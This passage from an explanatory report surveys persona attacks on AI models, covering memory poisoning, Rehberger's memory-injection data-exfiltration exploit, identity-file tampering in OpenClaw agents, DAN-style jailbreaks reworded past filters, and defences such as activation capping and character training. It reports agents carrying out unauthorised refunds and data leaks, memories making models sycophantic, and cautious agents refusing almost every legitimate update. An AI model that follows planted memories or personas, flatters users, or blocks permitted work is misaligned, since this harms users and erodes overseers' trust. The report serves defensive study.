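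Even a model that speaks as a character may not act as one. In one story that Zhang, Xu and colleagues used, a woman's persona put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and got a perfect score for her traits, but she backed down when the plot called for force, as did the same model without her persona. Across all the stories, the persona changed how forcefully a character acted at fewer than one in five decisions. Characters usually did cross a line when their persona called for it, but how well a character described itself did not predict how much its persona changed its choices.

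### From Paul to a persona attack

These results apply to attacks only by inference. Paul was a harmless persona, and Fraile Navarro tested one model in one software system. He uses "recovery" to mean the return of the assigned persona, whereas recovery from an attack means the return of the Assistant. Even without Paul's description, the system prompt was still that of a coding tool built around Claude, which may have made the agent more likely to call itself Claude.

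With those reservations, a character that a user installs in an ordinary chat resembles Paul without his anchor. It exists only in the conversation, while the operator's system prompt still describes a different one. It should be strong while the conversation is about it and weak after a stretch of routine requests, as the insider-trading broker was. A character in the system prompt should last longer, because the software supplies it again at every turn. Shah and colleagues' automated test covered only first replies, so it can't confirm this.

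Restating who the Assistant is should help for the same reason that restoring Paul's description did. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested something similar on 23 frontier models in long coding sessions, where some had drifted from the Assistant's usual manner without any attack. A single reminder largely restored that manner. The reminder also made models that had barely drifted sound more like the Assistant, so it seems to strengthen the manner in general rather than repair drift specifically. Compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift. Starting a new conversation removes the persona text, unless the product carries it over in saved memories.

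None of these remedies has been tested much on a harmful persona, and tone would be a poor measure of success. Paul's user could chat happily with an agent that no longer considered itself Paul. Similarly, a model might drop a villain's voice and remain willing to help with a crime, or keep the voice and refuse. A better test is to repeat a harmful request that the character had answered and see whether the model now refuses it. Even a refusal may not be permanent while the persona text is still in the context. Qwen moved towards the Assistant and away again several times in one conversation, and a question about the broker's past moved it back towards the broker.

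## How can an installed persona survive into later sessions?

The cook's pirate can return in a new conversation only if a person or program saves some of the text that produced him and supplies it again. DAN's users pasted the prompt into each new chat themselves. Memory features and personal agents save and resupply text automatically, sometimes including text nobody asked them to save.

### One entry, two sessions

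With a memory feature, a model writes a short note about a conversation during or after it, and the product stores the note with earlier ones. When a later conversation starts, the product selects some or all of the stored notes and inserts them into the new context, usually in the system prompt.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may save a memory at any turn, while Claude saves memories at the end of a session. ChatGPT has since moved further from note-taking. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that draws on many past conversations to keep a combined account of the user up to date. If the account records that the user is going to Singapore in July, the process later changes it to record that she went.

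Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the cycle as two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the set of entries stored before the first session. In that session, the user supplies U, which consists of a question q and any attached material d. W is whatever writes memories, and ∪ adds its output to M, giving the updated set M′. In a later session, the user supplies a new message U′, R picks entries from M′, and the language model G produces the reply y from U′ and those entries.

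Suppose the only memory entry about the cook is that she is allergic to nuts. On Monday she attaches a recipe (d), asks how long to simmer the stock and tells the assistant to call itself Captain (q). W adds an entry such as "User wants the assistant to call itself Captain", so M′ has two entries. On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks whether she can freeze risotto (U′). If the product inserts all stored entries, R returns both, and the assistant will probably reply as Captain.

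Some products instead select the entries closest in meaning to the new question. If the allergy scores 0.4 for similarity to the risotto question, the name scores 0.1 and there is room for one entry, R returns only the allergy. The Assistant then answers under its usual name, although the entry about Captain is still in storage and R could return it another day. The model might also receive the entry and ignore it. An entry therefore has an effect only if W writes it, R selects it and G acts on it.

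Much of Monday's conversation isn't carried over to Thursday. Captain may have spent nineteen turns insulting the cook's knife work, but unless W recorded that, Thursday's Captain could be the ordinary Assistant with a new name. He also has no earlier replies to be consistent with, so the character might start weaker. But it might last longer, because an entry in the system prompt stays in the context at every turn, as Paul's description did when his software worked properly.

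### What ChatGPT saves without being asked

OpenAI writes that ChatGPT's original memory feature, launched in April 2024, "relied on strong cues" such as an instruction to remember something. Records from real accounts suggest that the cues didn't have to be very strong. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. ChatGPT created all but 84 of the entries (96%) without a detected explicit request to save, change or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 memory updates.

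The 96% figure is probably somewhat too high. Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". The cook's instruction to use the name Captain contains no such phrase, so this method would have counted the resulting entry as one ChatGPT created without a request. The phrases they list are also all English, although 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even after a large correction, ChatGPT would still have created most entries without being asked.

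Most saved entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said, so a saved request about the assistant's name would probably be accurate. Dash and colleagues sorted entries by what they revealed about the user, such as health or a fear of failure, and their figures don't show how many described a character for the assistant. But OpenAI lists instructions about how ChatGPT should respond among the things its newer system should carry forward. A user who enjoys a pirate persona for a week may find that the system has saved it as a preference without her asking.

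### Where a character can be kept

Saved memory is only one of the places where text can be stored between sessions. The table compares it with four others. Details vary by product.

| Carrier | Who can write it | Who can see it | When the software loads it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The model or a background process, prompted by the user or by material the model reads | The user, as a list of entries or a summary | In new conversations, all at once or by selection | Delete or correct the entry, or turn memory off |
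| Custom instructions (standing preferences in the settings) | The user | The user | In every new conversation | Edit or clear the field |
| Shared custom chatbot | The person who built it | The builder; other users usually see only a name and description | In every conversation with that chatbot | Stop using it; the builder or the company can change or withdraw it |
| Identity file | The agent's owner, or the agent itself | Anyone with access to the agent's files | At the start of every session | Edit the file or restore a clean copy |
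| Summary that replaces old turns | The model | Depends on the software | At every turn after the replacement | Start without the summary, or let a later summary omit the character |

Custom instructions, shared chatbots and identity files supply the same words in every session, so a character several paragraphs long carries over in full, including its manner and its attitude to rules. With memories and summaries, a model rewrites the character first and could reduce a detailed persona to one sentence. Even one sentence may matter, since a villain's name alone made GPT-3.5-turbo much more compliant in the experiment by Collu and colleagues.

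Software usually uses a summary of old turns to continue the same conversation, but it can also use one to start a new session. The model that writes the summary selects what is important enough to keep, so it may drop a character that the user wanted or preserve one that she had forgotten. Willison (2026) quotes a September 2026 OpenAI report about a model in training that wrote a persona into its own summary. A later summary omitted the persona, which had no observed effect on the model's behaviour.

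The carriers also suit different attackers. A user who wants a permanent DAN to get past the safeguards can put the character in their own custom instructions. An outsider can't normally reach those settings, but can write a web page, an email or a document and wait for somebody's assistant to read it. Nearly all the research on tampering with memory concerns attacks by outsiders, where the user is the victim.

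### Rehberger's false memories

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that such an outsider could write to ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, examined connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing as routes. According to press coverage excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, he planted entries describing the user as a 102-year-old who lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat. ChatGPT then took them into account in later conversations.

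Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June he sent a more alarming demonstration, in which opening an untrusted page or document planted an entry that made the ChatGPT app for macOS send the user's messages and its replies to an outside server, in that conversation and in every new one. OpenAI fixed the app in September, and Rehberger disclosed the attack at a conference on 20 September.

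The fix closed the channel through which the data left, but an untrusted page could still write memories, as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, his post on the disclosure, explains. He advised users to check their stored entries regularly and delete any that looked wrong. The entry in the June demonstration was an instruction that could have changed what ChatGPT did for weeks, but it left ChatGPT's persona unchanged. Nobody would have noticed, because the user would still have been talking to the same polite Assistant.

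Others have since tried the idea for commercial purposes. Microsoft (2026) reports finding links on real websites that are meant to plant memories in visitors' assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Rehberger showed that the attack could work, and Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured how often each step succeeds. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the planted entry does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker in their study controls one document and cannot access the user's memory or later conversations. An automated search produced a reusable passage that could carry any false entry the attacker chose.

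The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 things that an attacker might want the assistant to remember. Of these, 500 concerned how the assistant converses, including its preferences, beliefs and persona, and 200 concerned an agent's actions, such as how it handles files. A judge model counted an entry as stored only if it kept the attacker's meaning. For the later steps, the researchers put planted entries among harmless ones and opened a new session without the original document. Half of the new tasks were related to the planted entry.

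For the entries about conversation, the results were:

| Step (%) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, when the model writes its own memories | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Stored, when a separate program writes them | 80.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Selected for a related task | 94 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 95 |
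| Selected for an unrelated task | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Changed the reply on a related task, once selected | 42 | 54 | 69 | 83 | 78 | 85 |
| Changed the reply on an unrelated task, once selected | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The two GPT models saved almost anything but were the least likely to act on it later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved planted entries much less often, but acted on 69% of those that reached it in a related conversation. The full three-step attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones.

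Entries about agent actions were harder to plant. When models wrote their own memories, the storage rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. Once retrieved for a related task, the entries led the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases. The paper's introduction calls these percentages retrieval rates, but its abstract and table show that they measure use after retrieval. The full sequence, from storage to action, succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks.

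These rates depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer planted entries when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the entry 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. But the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment, so these counts confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't measure how often attacks on them succeed in general.

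Warnings in the system prompt protected some models better than others. The best set, refined by another automated search, cut storage of conversational entries to between 0% and 6.2%. When the attack text was optimised against these warnings, storage rose to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini.

The gap between related and unrelated tasks makes it hard to predict what would happen to a character. A false preference for a brand of drink is relevant when the user goes shopping, but a character has no topic and is supposed to be present whether she asks about risotto or tax. A product that selects memories by similarity to the request would usually leave Captain out, while one that inserts every memory would always include him, and an instruction about the assistant's name applies to any reply. The low rates for unrelated tasks may therefore understate how often a stored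 persona would appear.

### Memories that spill into other subjects

Harmless memory entries can influence conversations where they don't belong. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with no attacker involved. Each of their 500 tests put 4 to 16 plausible memories about a user in the system prompt and added a new question. In 200 tests, some of the memories concerned a different part of the user's life from the question. In another 200, the question had an objective answer, but the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity. The remaining 100 questions required a memory to answer well, so that a model couldn't succeed by ignoring memory.

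A judge model scored how badly the memories had distorted each reply, from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate was 53% for memories that inappropriately affected replies on another subject, and 97% for memories that led the model to agree with the user instead of answering accurately.

The difference between this 53% and the 0% to 6% in the sleeper study probably comes from how the researchers chose their tests. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also worked on models outside the search. Their rates show that current models can't reliably disregard a memory, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would meet the problem.

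The second result is also relevant to character, because the model became more flattering even though the stored text only described the user and contained no instruction to be agreeable. Evidently, a memory can change how an assistant behaves in later sessions without describing an assistant.

### Identity files in OpenClaw

A personal agent carries more between sessions than a chatbot does. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenClaw the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. OpenClaw has full access to its owner's computer, where it runs, and can use services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. It loads a set of saved files into the model's context at the start of every session, and it edits those files itself as it learns.

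Wang and colleagues divide this saved state into three kinds. Identity files, such as SOUL.md, hold the agent's persona, values and operating rules, along with a profile of its owner. A memory file holds facts and preferences. Skills are add-on abilities made of written instructions and sometimes code. The researchers tampered with one kind at a time and then, usually in a separate session, sent a request that gave the agent an opportunity to do harm. The 12 scenarios included leaks of financial data and unauthorised refunds. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without stopping to ask, and they checked the outcome in the email account, the payment system or the files.

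| Harmful action carried out (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Identity files | 85.4 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Memory file | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 44.2 | 74.4 |
| Skills | 88.5 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 68.3 |

Identity files look the safest of the three only because agents were more reluctant to change them. Averaged over the four models, the agent accepted 84% of changes to identity files and 97% of changes to memory. In further runs where the researchers made sure the change was in place, the harmful action followed equally often for both, about 80% of the time. An agent seems to trust its identity files about as much as its memory.

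It is less certain how easily a stranger could make such changes. The test software sent its prompts through Telegram, which owners use to talk to their agents, so the agents may have treated the prompts as requests from their owners. Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. The agent's instructions forbade it to change its own files because of an email. The challenge tested whether the agent would reveal the secret, not whether it would change its files, but the result suggests that an agent can resist outside text better than the main experiment shows.

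Wang and colleagues also told agents to be cautious about editing their memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The agents then accepted an average of 5% of attacks, down from 87%, but only about 6% of legitimate updates, down from 100%. They were refusing almost every change rather than identifying the harmful ones. That may be acceptable for an identity file, since an owner rarely needs to redefine who the agent is, but it would defeat the purpose of a memory file, which should record something new every day.

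The "identity" results need careful reading as evidence about personas, because the category mixes changes to the agent's persona and rules with false entries in the owner's profile. One such entry presented an attacker's address as trustworthy. An agent that sends tax records to that address still has its own persona but is acting on false information. The study measured harmful actions and did not test who the agent took itself to be.

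### A "memory" that ends with the conversation

*Persona Attack* (Park, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests persistence only within a session, although its title suggests the missing experiment across sessions. The researchers report a "memory injection" jailbreak that has the model imitate another language model, and they write that the memory of earlier instructions gives it a new personality. This memory is the transcript of the current conversation, and the tests don't open a second one. In one condition, the researchers' software pasted the earlier exchanges in front of each new message. In the other, OpenAI's programming interface or a software library called LangChain kept track of them.

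On GPT-4o, the attack avoided a refusal on 75% of 60 harmful questions when everything arrived in a single message. When the instructions came over several turns, the rate was 88% with pasted history and 95% with history kept by the interface, a difference of only four questions. On the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the three rates were 20%, 5% and 35%, so spreading out the instructions made the attack less effective with pasted history.

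Park and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of history to how each updates its memory. But both kinds should give the model much the same text, because a linked conversation also resends the old messages. Differences in how the two programs formatted that text seem a likelier cause, at least for Llama, though the experiment doesn't separate the explanations.

### Does the whole character come back?

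None of this research separately measures whether a complete character returns in a later session. Rehberger planted facts and an instruction, and the entries in PersistBench described users. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues included personas among the entries they planted, but their main results pool these with preferences and beliefs. The OpenClaw results have the same limitation. The 74% rate for tampering with a memory file therefore can't be used as the probability that an installed persona will return in a later session.

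The best reason to expect that a full description would carry a persona into a later session is Paul, who kept answering as himself as long as the software supplied his description. The spores that Adele Lopez described rely on the same kind of detailed text. An attacker who could replace an agent's identity file could also supply a full description.

A memory entry is less promising for the attacker, and its grammar may matter as much as its length. "User wants the assistant to call itself Captain" describes the user, so a model can read it and know about Captain without speaking as him. Similarly, the agents that had lost Paul's description could discuss Paul while calling themselves Claude. The model might also adopt the name as a courtesy and still refuse everything the Assistant would refuse.

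An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by installing a harmful character in one conversation and then opening three kinds of new session. The first would contain no saved text, the second would contain the memory entry the product wrote on its own, and the third would contain the full original description, placed where the entry would be in the context. In each session, researchers would ask the model who it was and then repeat a request that the character had answered but the Assistant refuses. If the character's behavior returned only with the full description, the product's rewriting would have removed the dangerous part. If it also returned with the memory entry, that short text would be enough to restore the persona.

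## What keeps the Assistant in place, and at what cost?

A developer can intervene in a persona attack when the text arrives, while the model computes its reply, before the reply goes out, or when a program saves something for later. Training can also change the model before an attack begins. Where a defence acts matters because one that blocks a villain persona's first answer may do nothing about a memory entry that brings the persona back in a later conversation.

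### Blocking prompts that developers already know

Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The 55 prompts from the eleven large clusters, including DAN's, succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. On that last version, 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9%) succeeded less than 10% of the time.

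With no jailbreak, the model answered 41.6% of the questions in November, almost the same share as in March, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. But it still refused when the researchers combined the failed jailbreak prompts with a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is. It was evidently reacting to the prompts, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

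Small rewordings weakened that safeguard. Changing 1% to 10% of the words raised the success rate of the best prompts from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average success rate over all the prompts rose to 38.8% at most, well below the March figure. Either the rewording also damaged some prompts, or OpenAI had done more than recognise familiar text. Three prompts from smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording, perhaps because OpenAI hadn't come across them.

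A defence that recognises an attack by its wording covers only text the developer has seen and close variations of it. This is still useful, because most people who try a jailbreak copy an existing one. According to Understanding AI, developers have mostly stopped persona jailbreaks by casual users, though experts still break safeguards regularly. But anyone can describe the same character in new words, and a memory feature may do so automatically when it summarises a long description.

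### Keeping activations near the Assistant

Activation capping ignores the wording and sets a minimum for the model's position on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the Assistant from played characters. As the model processes each token, Lu and colleagues replace its activations using this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The function min picks the smaller of two numbers, and the arrow means the result replaces the old h.

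If the projection is 2 and the threshold is 5, the difference is −3, so "min" returns −3. Subtracting −3 times v adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, the difference is 1, so "min" returns 0 and nothing changes. In the earlier two-number example, where the axis was (0.8, 0.6), activations of (1, 2) have a projection of 2, and the cap changes them to (3.4, 3.8).

The cap changes only the position along the axis. In that example, the angel and the demon share a position on it, so the cap moves them equally and leaves them as far apart as before. If a real model represents malice partly along other directions, capping may leave some of that malice in place.

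To choose the minimum, τ, Lu and colleagues measured the positions of 912,000 replies, from the Assistant and from played roles, and tried several percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They place the Assistant's average reply at about the same point, so they presumably count percentiles from the Assistant's end of the axis. A minimum near the Assistant's average will also alter many of its ordinary replies, so side effects are worth checking.

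The researchers had to cap several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 persona attacks, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four capability tests: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence.

Without a cap, these attacks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves more than a quarter of replies harmful. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same tests they report, so the reduction could be smaller on new attacks.

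They also replayed whole conversations with the cap in place. Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. In another replay, it stopped encouraging a user's delusions about having discovered a conscious AI. These are only case studies, but they suggest the cap keeps working after the first reply.

Capping requires access to the activations, so only whoever runs the model can apply it, and someone running an open model can leave it out. Lu and colleagues did not test it on frontier or reasoning models, or against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who knew about the cap could look for characters that stay malicious despite it.

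Strengthening refusal is an alternative to measuring characters, but its results have been mixed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) amplified a model's internal refusal direction during role-play attacks. In one test, the number of replies that opened with a refusal rose from 13 to 169 out of 200, but at least 28 of those went on to comply, and the attack's success rate only halved. On Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 63.5% to 78.0%.

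Attacks still succeeded 79.5% of the time when only the persona was suppressed, but amplifying refusal as well cut that to 17.5%. Refusal and character therefore seem to be partly separate problems. The combined method was developed for models with a different architecture from most chatbots, so its figures may not carry over.

### Steering during training

Researchers can also change activations while training a model. Preventative steering does this with persona vectors, the directions for single traits that Chen's team developed. While training the model on new data, a developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, to its activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fitting the data then requires less of a shift in that direction, so the model's weights should not pick up the trait. The developer removes the vector once training ends.

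In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined how such steering affects refusals. They trained three fairly small open models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). With the strongest steering against hallucination, the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still scored 77.3% for hallucination.

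Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the safety results were mixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests succeeded more often in one test (11.9%, up from 8.2%), while in another the model complied slightly less with unsafe requests. General-knowledge scores barely changed throughout, so they could not be used to detect any of these changes.

The large improvement may mostly have repaired damage from the hallucination data, which seems to have weakened refusals on its own. Every figure also comes from a single run. Still, the result is a reason for caution about activation capping, whose four capability tests don't show how it affects harmful requests that involve no persona.

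### Training a sturdier character

AI companies train the Assistant's character deliberately, but they haven't published the full method. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous assistant, a loving one and a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-looking advice. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained three small models to prefer those answers to their own. Each small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which the researchers used for further training.

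To test how persistent the characters were, the researchers added instructions to drop all role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Characters set only by a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Trained characters were generally easier for the classifier to recognise.

Their next test is more relevant to persistence. The original model wrote the first reply, and the character-trained model wrote the second after the user asked to hear more. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models not trained on the self-written material, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, respectively. So a trained character can usually return, at least for one turn, even when the transcript contains a reply in another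 voice.

These tests measured manner, and Maiya and colleagues did not check whether their models resist persona attacks. Telling a model to drop a role is also different from giving it a villain to play. The same method trained the saboteur, so it strengthens whichever character the trainer chooses. Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability from the training except for the saboteur, but in their table, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% for the loving character. Qwen's other scores held steady or rose.

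Another approach is to train the model to answer as it would have without the persona text. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Their attack supplies harmless-looking facts about a person's life until the model starts answering as that person. They used 200 prompts built from facts about Hitler and trained the model towards the answers it gave when those facts were removed. They then tested it on 44 characters, 43 of them new.

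Two of the four training methods stopped the model from adopting any of the identities. One of the two kept the model's answers sound when the facts described a harmless person, but the other made those answers worse. Training on one villain carried over to dozens of other characters, so the model must have learned something broader than a list of forbidden prompts. The questions were about identity and values, so the results don't show that the model would refuse to help a criminal.

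*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) directly targets persona jailbreaks. Its method searches for characters that get harmful answers and trains the model to make the same safety decision with or without them. The paper reports far fewer successful attacks, while the model still complied with most harmless requests. If this holds up against new attackers, it is close to ideal, because the model could still play a character such as a pirate without changing its safety decisions.

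Developers can also try to train particular characters out of a model. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tested this with five unwanted personas on Llama 3.1 8B and scored how well each was suppressed, out of 100. The scores stayed at 86.5 or above over five turns of conversation, even with the instruction to play the character still in place. They held up less well when an attacker model rewrote its prompt five times. The sycophantic persona's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5, while the evil persona's remained at 91.5.

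### Rules and protective personas

Developers publish rules that describe the behaviour this training should produce. Under OpenAI's specification, playing a character never overrides the fixed safety rules, but models don't always comply. Researchers have therefore also tried giving the model a protective character.

Collu and colleagues wanted GPT-3.5 to be able to play criminals while refusing anything that OpenAI's policies prohibited. Their first defence gave the model a single ethical persona, and they tried several. A cybersecurity expert persona failed to stop the attack after a few messages, and one devoted to OpenAI's policies refused to play villains at all. The most promising was a good Samaritan placed in ChatGPT's custom instructions. It answered some questions about a criminal character while declining to play him, but it sometimes gave away information it should have withheld.

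The second defence named a group of experts, such as a lawyer and a cybersecurity specialist, and told the model to answer as if these experts were checking its reply. Both defences stopped all 29 jailbreaks that had worked without them. In one of these jailbreaks, a supervillain was meant to explain his plan to a hero, but with the good Samaritan defence in place, the hero persuaded him to reform.

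Those 29 prompts came from just four templates, and the researchers did not rewrite them to get past the defences. As a drawback, the defended model often refused to play unethical characters, and it wouldn't explain how to make a fire until the user specified a campfire. When the protective text was only the first message of a chat, the model sometimes stopped following it. Paul's case suggests fixing this by supplying the text again at every turn.

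A protective text may also help for reasons unrelated to the character it describes. *ContextEcho* compared its reminder with a placebo that had the same structure but no mention of identity. The reminder raised drifted models' compliance with strict output formats by 8.1 percentage points, but the placebo did just as well. Collu and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their success could have come from any long instruction about safety.

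### Judging the answer, whoever is speaking

A separate classifier can check each reply and block the harmful ones without identifying the character that wrote them. Shen and colleagues tested three external safeguards on GPT-3.5, two that checked the model's replies and one that screened only the user's question. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks replies, did best but cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by only 9.1 percentage points. The other reply checker cut it by 3.0 points and the question screener by 1.9. OpenAI's tool had a larger effect on the most effective prompt, cutting its success rate from 99.4% to 56.3%.

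A reply could be harmful without containing the language a classifier screened for. In one case, ChatGPT advised the user to write racial slurs but wrote none itself. These safeguards date from 2023, and newer ones may do much better. But harmless framing can still mislead an automated judge, and a talkative character may produce a lot of it.

The judge can also be another persona. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest character that reviews what the main one writes. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main character, the reviewer never approved a harmful reply. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer succeeded after about four tries on average, mostly through role-play. A simple addition to the reviewer's instructions protected it on one of the two models. A reviewing persona is still open to persona attacks, but the attacker has to fool both characters.

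*Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares the user's messages and the agent's replies with the role the operator intended. A banking agent, for example, should stay within banking. This could catch a character that strays from the job without saying anything obviously harmful. The test covers four kinds of work and assumes a hostile user. It doesn't run the agents' tools, so it can't show whether the guardrail prevents an unauthorised action partway through a task.

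### Getting a character out of memory

None of these methods removes a saved character. If a classifier blocks Captain's answer, the memory entry that describes him remains. Memory controls act on the stored text itself, but this report infers their likely effects from how memory works, not from tests on saved characters.

Review lets the user see what the product has saved. She would easily spot an instruction about the assistant's name in a short list, but might miss a remark about its attitude in a long summary. A record of where each entry came from would help with tampering by outsiders, since an entry from a web page deserves more suspicion than one she typed. The record wouldn't stop a user who deliberately saves a permanent DAN, because it would correctly show that the user wrote the entry.

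Deleting a memory entry removes the text that brings the character back. But a background process that draws on old conversations, as ChatGPT's newer memory does, might write the entry again unless the user also deletes those conversations. A session without memory doesn't delete the saved text, but it should bring the Assistant back immediately if no custom instruction or identity file also describes the character. If the same request gets a different answer with memory off, something in memory is probably responsible, but replies vary, so one comparison isn't enough.

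### Which defences work after the first reply?

Most published success rates cover one reply, even for defences that should keep working throughout a conversation.

| Defence | When it acts | Longest relevant test | Effect on a saved character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known wording | When familiar text reaches the model | First reply | Probably misses a reworded memory entry |
| Activation capping | At every token | Several full conversations, as case studies | Should weaken it in each new session, but leaves the entry in place |
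| Training the model's character or safety decisions | Through the weights, in every session | Second reply for character training, five turns for persona unlearning | Should resist it, but leaves the entry in place |
| Protective persona | While its text is in the context | One attack replayed over several turns | Competes with it if the software loads both |
| Output classifier | On every reply it checks | First reply | Can block harmful answers, but leaves the character in place |
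| Memory controls | Before saving, between sessions or at the start of one | Planted entries and file edits, not whole characters | Can prevent, remove or bypass it |

To guard against lasting characters, a developer would need at least one defence that covers every turn and one that controls what gets saved. Combining training against persona attacks with memory controls looks most sensible, with a classifier to catch answers that get through. No one has published a test of that combination on a character that returns in a new session.

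### The cost to fiction, companions and operators

Novelists need an Assistant that can write convincingly as somebody else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified internal features that push a model towards storytelling, and found that they also move it away from the Assistant and towards playing other characters. The paper suggests that the two shifts may rely partly on the same mechanisms. If so, a cap that keeps the model near the Assistant could make its stories duller even when nobody is attacking it. None of the four capability tests for capping measured fiction, so it is still unknown whether this happens.

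Makers of companion apps want a character that never breaks role. The stress test in *Deep Persona* (2026) gives a character a request outside its role, such as asking a therapy persona to bake a carrot cake. The character passes only if it refuses in its own voice, so it fails if it supplies a recipe or gives a standard refusal. In a related test, the evaluator mentions a made-up shared memory, and the character fails if it says it is an AI.

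A defence that just brings the Assistant back would fail these tests, but it could pass them by changing only the decision and keeping the character's voice. Qwen came fairly close to this in the capped broker example, where it still accepted the role but turned its advice towards legal options. Holding a companion character too firmly is also risky, because some users become dependent or delusional, and a character that never breaks could harm them.

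Operators who give the Assistant a custom personality may change its safety without meaning to. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* rewrote each of its persona descriptions ten times and found broadly consistent effects for a given model and attack. The personality seems to matter more than its wording, so an operator can't rely on rewording the description to fix a weakness.

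How safe a personality is also depends on how the operator installs it. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that a character could rank as more dangerous than others when set by a prompt, but less dangerous than others when set by steering the model's activations. An operator who tests a friendly shop assistant with a system prompt and then releases a steered version would have to repeat the safety tests.

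## Does an installed persona show anything about the assistant's own character?

A sceptic can argue that a model that plays a villain at a user's request shows only that it can play one, just as an actor's performance as a poisoner tells us nothing about his own wishes. This seems right about motives. But unlike the actor, who poisons nobody, a model that writes out a working recipe while playing a poisoner has actually supplied the recipe. What else the performance shows depends on what sort of thing the Assistant is, and researchers disagree about that.

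### Roles with nobody behind them

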